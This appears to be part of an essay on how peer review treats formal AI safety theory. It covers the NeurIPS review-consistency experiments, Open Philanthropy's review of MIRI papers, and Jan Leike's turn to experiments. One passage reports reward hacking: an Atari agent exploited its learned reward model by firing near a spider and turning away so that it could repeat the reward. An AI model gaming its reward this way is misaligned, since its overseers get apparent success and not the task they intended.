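In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees review a tenth of the submissions. Lawrence's *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives the results for 166 papers:

| | First committee accepted | First committee rejected |
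|---|---|---|
| Second committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Second committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26 per cent. The rate was this low only because both committees rejected most papers. The first committee accepted 43 papers, and the second rejected 21 of those, almost half. Still, two committees that picked the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on about 39 per cent, so the referees' judgement had some effect on the decisions.

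NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of papers, and that about half the list of accepted papers would change if the review were run again. The true disagreement may be slightly lower, because NeurIPS found 50 pairs in which the authors replied only to the referees who had given higher scores, which probably pushed the two decisions further apart.

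The 2014 table also gives a rough measure of how well one committee's decision predicts another's. A paper that the first committee accepted had a 51 per cent chance of acceptance by the second, compared with 18 per cent for a paper that the first rejected. Committees may disagree partly because papers have no single true quality for referees to find. In a related survey, NeurIPS's *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, even co-authors disagreed about the merits of their joint papers.

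This much randomness weakens any argument from the history of a single paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding experiments raises a paper's chance of acceptance from 20 to 30 per cent. The chance that a conference rejects the paper without experiments and then accepts it with them is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 per cent. If experiments make no difference and every submission has a 25 per cent chance, the same thing happens 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19 per cent, of the time. These figures are so close that an author who sees this happen learns very little about whether experiments sway referees. To detect a difference between 20 and 30 per cent reliably, a researcher would need about 290 papers with experiments and 290 without, and formal safety has probably produced far fewer without.

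Authors can also resubmit rejected papers. A paper with a 25 per cent chance of acceptance each time has a 58 per cent chance of being accepted within three attempts. A published paper may therefore have been rejected several times, while an equally good one may remain a preprint because its authors gave up after the first rejection.

The strong form of the common account is easier to test, because a firm requirement for experiments would have kept out every paper without them. NeurIPS accepted at least four formal safety papers without experiments between 2018 and 2022. These may have been lucky exceptions, but if referees accepted only 5 per cent of such papers, four acceptances would have taken about 80 submissions, compared with 16 at the usual rate. Eighty seems high for so small a field, though this is a guess without a count of the submissions.

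### Who submits

As the first section explained, most papers in the proceedings can have experiments even if referees have no preference for them. If authors submit 40 formal safety papers with experiments and 4 without (again invented numbers), and referees accept a quarter of each, the proceedings contain ten with experiments and one without. The proceedings would contain the same numbers if authors had submitted 12 papers without experiments and referees had accepted only one of them, a third of the rate for the others, so a reader can't tell from the proceedings alone whether referees preferred papers with experiments.

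Referees could be biased against theory even if they accepted theory and experimental papers at equal rates. Authors who expect referees to be hard on pure theory may submit only their best theory papers. Referees could then hold theory to a higher standard and still accept a quarter of these papers, along with a quarter of a more ordinary set of experimental papers.

There is some evidence that authors choose their work with such things in mind. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* argues that the field's emphasis on performance steers later researchers towards it. By contrast, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in 2016 that MIRI looked for questions that did not suit established methods and subfields, and that such problems are "often an awkward fit for academia".

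Published referee reports may also omit the reason for a decision. After NeurIPS released its 2025 decisions, some authors asked why they could not reply when area chairs raised issues that the referees had not. A count of complaints in the referee reports would miss these issues.

### A funder's referees

In 2016 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy arranged a review of MIRI's theoretical work that resembled peer review. MIRI supplied five recent results that it considered noteworthy. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers took part, and seven of the outside reviewers were computer science professors. Open Philanthropy summarised their view of most of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It recommended a grant of $500,000,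 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

The exception was Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, which came with a working program. The paper is about software that checks proofs about its own future versions. Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so it can't simply be used to prove that a successor with the same logic is reliable. In their solution, one version can trust n generations of successors, the next can trust n − 1, and so on. They built a prototype in HOL, a logic that computers use to check proofs. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer guesses that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project, and notes that nobody had yet tried the method on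 a program that updates itself.

Two other papers had algorithms but no programs, and their reviewers were much less impressed. *Inductive Coherence*, a forerunner of logical induction, describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. One reviewer objected that its running time grows double-exponentially. If it grew like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, for example, stage 10 would take about 10³⁰⁸ steps. The same reviewer suspected that no program could determine how close an early estimate was to its final value. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved a similar limitation for logical inductors. A second reviewer wanted natural examples in which the method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not.

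The other paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, is about forecasting questions whose answers arrive late. If the answer to question n takes eⁿ steps to arrive, a forecaster has only 13 answers after a million steps. With such delays, no method is guaranteed to keep up with the best forecaster in a group. The paper instead describes an algorithm that eventually matches a forecaster whose predictions are the best possible given the evidence, if the group contains one.

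The paper's two outside reviewers agreed about its importance but disagreed about nearly everything else. One listed earlier work on delayed answers, including a theorem that already allowed unbounded delays, while the other knew of no previous work on unbounded delays. The first found gaps in the main proof and thought a correct write-up would take an expert a month or two. The second thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, and complained that the authors cared about "simply decidability" and not efficiency.

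None of the four outside reviewers of these two papers asked for an experiment, though the request for natural examples was similar. They mostly wanted faster algorithms, better motivation or tighter proofs. This supports the common account's claim about tractable solutions. But the reviewers were advising a funder that had asked how much the results contributed to a particular research goal, and conference referees might use different criteria. It is also hard to draw conclusions from the success of the paper with a prototype, because it was on a different subject and had only one outside reviewer.

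In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) rejected the complaint about speed, writing that MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms". MIRI had started from Solomonoff's method, which is uncomputable, so any algorithm that finished was progress. He accepted several other criticisms, including the lack of natural examples, and said that a colleague had posted clarifications of the proof.

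Before the reviews, Soares had also sent Open Philanthropy his predictions, based partly on reports that MIRI had received from IJCAI. He expected most reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* to find it well written and correct, but to doubt that the mathematics was hard and to wonder what problem it solved or what applications it had. He did not predict complaints about missing experiments. His testimony is useful because he had read conference reports on this kind of theory, but it is one person's paraphrase, and he was not always right about reviewers. He wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect, and a reviewer then found the gaps in its proof.

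### A very positive review of logical induction

The fifth result, logical induction, had no outside review in 2016 because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. A year later Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, largely because of a very positive review of this work. The unnamed reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field.

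At least one leading machine learning researcher thought highly of a theory that had no experiments and an algorithm far too slow to use. But this reviewer was unusual. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work, and most of its own advisers' opinions still left it sceptical.

Open Philanthropy saw these reactions at first hand. It believed that safety research works best in close contact with the latest machine learning, though it described this belief as an intuition. In 2016 it said that it might judge MIRI's new machine learning agenda more favourably than the theoretical one. A researcher who needed a grant therefore had a reason to run experiments, whatever conference referees wanted.

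### Why Jan Leike left AIXI

Jan Leike, who wrote or co-wrote many of the results on AIXI and reflective oracles in earlier sections, later led a team at DeepMind that trained agents from human feedback. He explained the change to Lucas Perry in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). When he became interested in the subject in 2012, it was unclear how anyone would build advanced AI, so he worked on theory that would apply to any design. Then DQN and AlphaGo convinced him that deep reinforcement learning worked.

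Leike's mathematical tools did not carry over. Researchers had proved that learning succeeds in small MDPs, where the agent can keep a separate estimate for every state. When an agent has to approximate those estimates with a formula, the guarantees can fail even in an MDP with two states, and deep networks are even harder to analyse. He concluded that he could either try to develop a theory that many clever people had failed to find or run experiments on existing systems.

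Jan Leike's experiments showed him how particular systems failed. In the Atari game *Hero*, his team trained an agent with a reward model, a network that learns from human feedback which behaviour to reward. The agent learned to stand next to a spider, start firing and turn away, because the model rewarded shots that looked about to hit. The spider survived, so the agent could do it again. In an earlier interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he described similar failures when people stopped giving feedback during training. The theory of corrupted rewards covers such errors in general, but the experiments also pointed to a practical remedy, which was to keep people giving feedback while the agent learned.

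None of these reasons involves referees. His theoretical work was also doing well when he made the change. UAI had just given him its Best Student Paper award for the work on Thompson sampling, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*. His one relevant remark about publishing, made to Perry, was about mathematics. He said his mistake had been to get lost in technical details that matter for publishing a paper on AIXI but reveal little about real systems.

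Leike's account is good evidence of his own motives, but his claim that theory alone can't make advanced AI safe by informing a few design decisions is a judgement about the future. His case also suggests that safety papers with experiments became more common partly because, by the late 2010s, researchers had learning agents worth experimenting on.

### Alignment tracks and other new routes

AAAI had an alignment track in 2025 and accepted the paper on the partially observable off-switch game, which had no experiments. This isn't evidence that AAAI changed what it accepts, since it had already accepted "Agent Incentives" and the paper on BoMAI.

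NeurIPS authors can also present papers that a journal has already accepted, without having to persuade the main track's referees. NeurIPS (2026) announced 88 papers for this year's journal track: 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. This route could suit papers with long proofs, such as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theory of imitation, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2022. But the announcement counts papers by journal, not by subject, so it doesn't show how many concern formal safety. The whole track is also less than 2 per cent of the size of the 2025 main track.

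NeurIPS has also opened a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. It said that many authors had submitted "semi-technical papers" and that it gave priority to clear papers with easily accessible positions. An informal argument about alignment may fit there better than a long proof.

The planned alignment journal is the venue most clearly meant for theory that conferences might not accept. Its referees would be alignment specialists, so its decisions would be weak evidence of what machine learning referees prefer. The journal could still collect useful evidence by asking authors where they had previously submitted each paper and why it was rejected.
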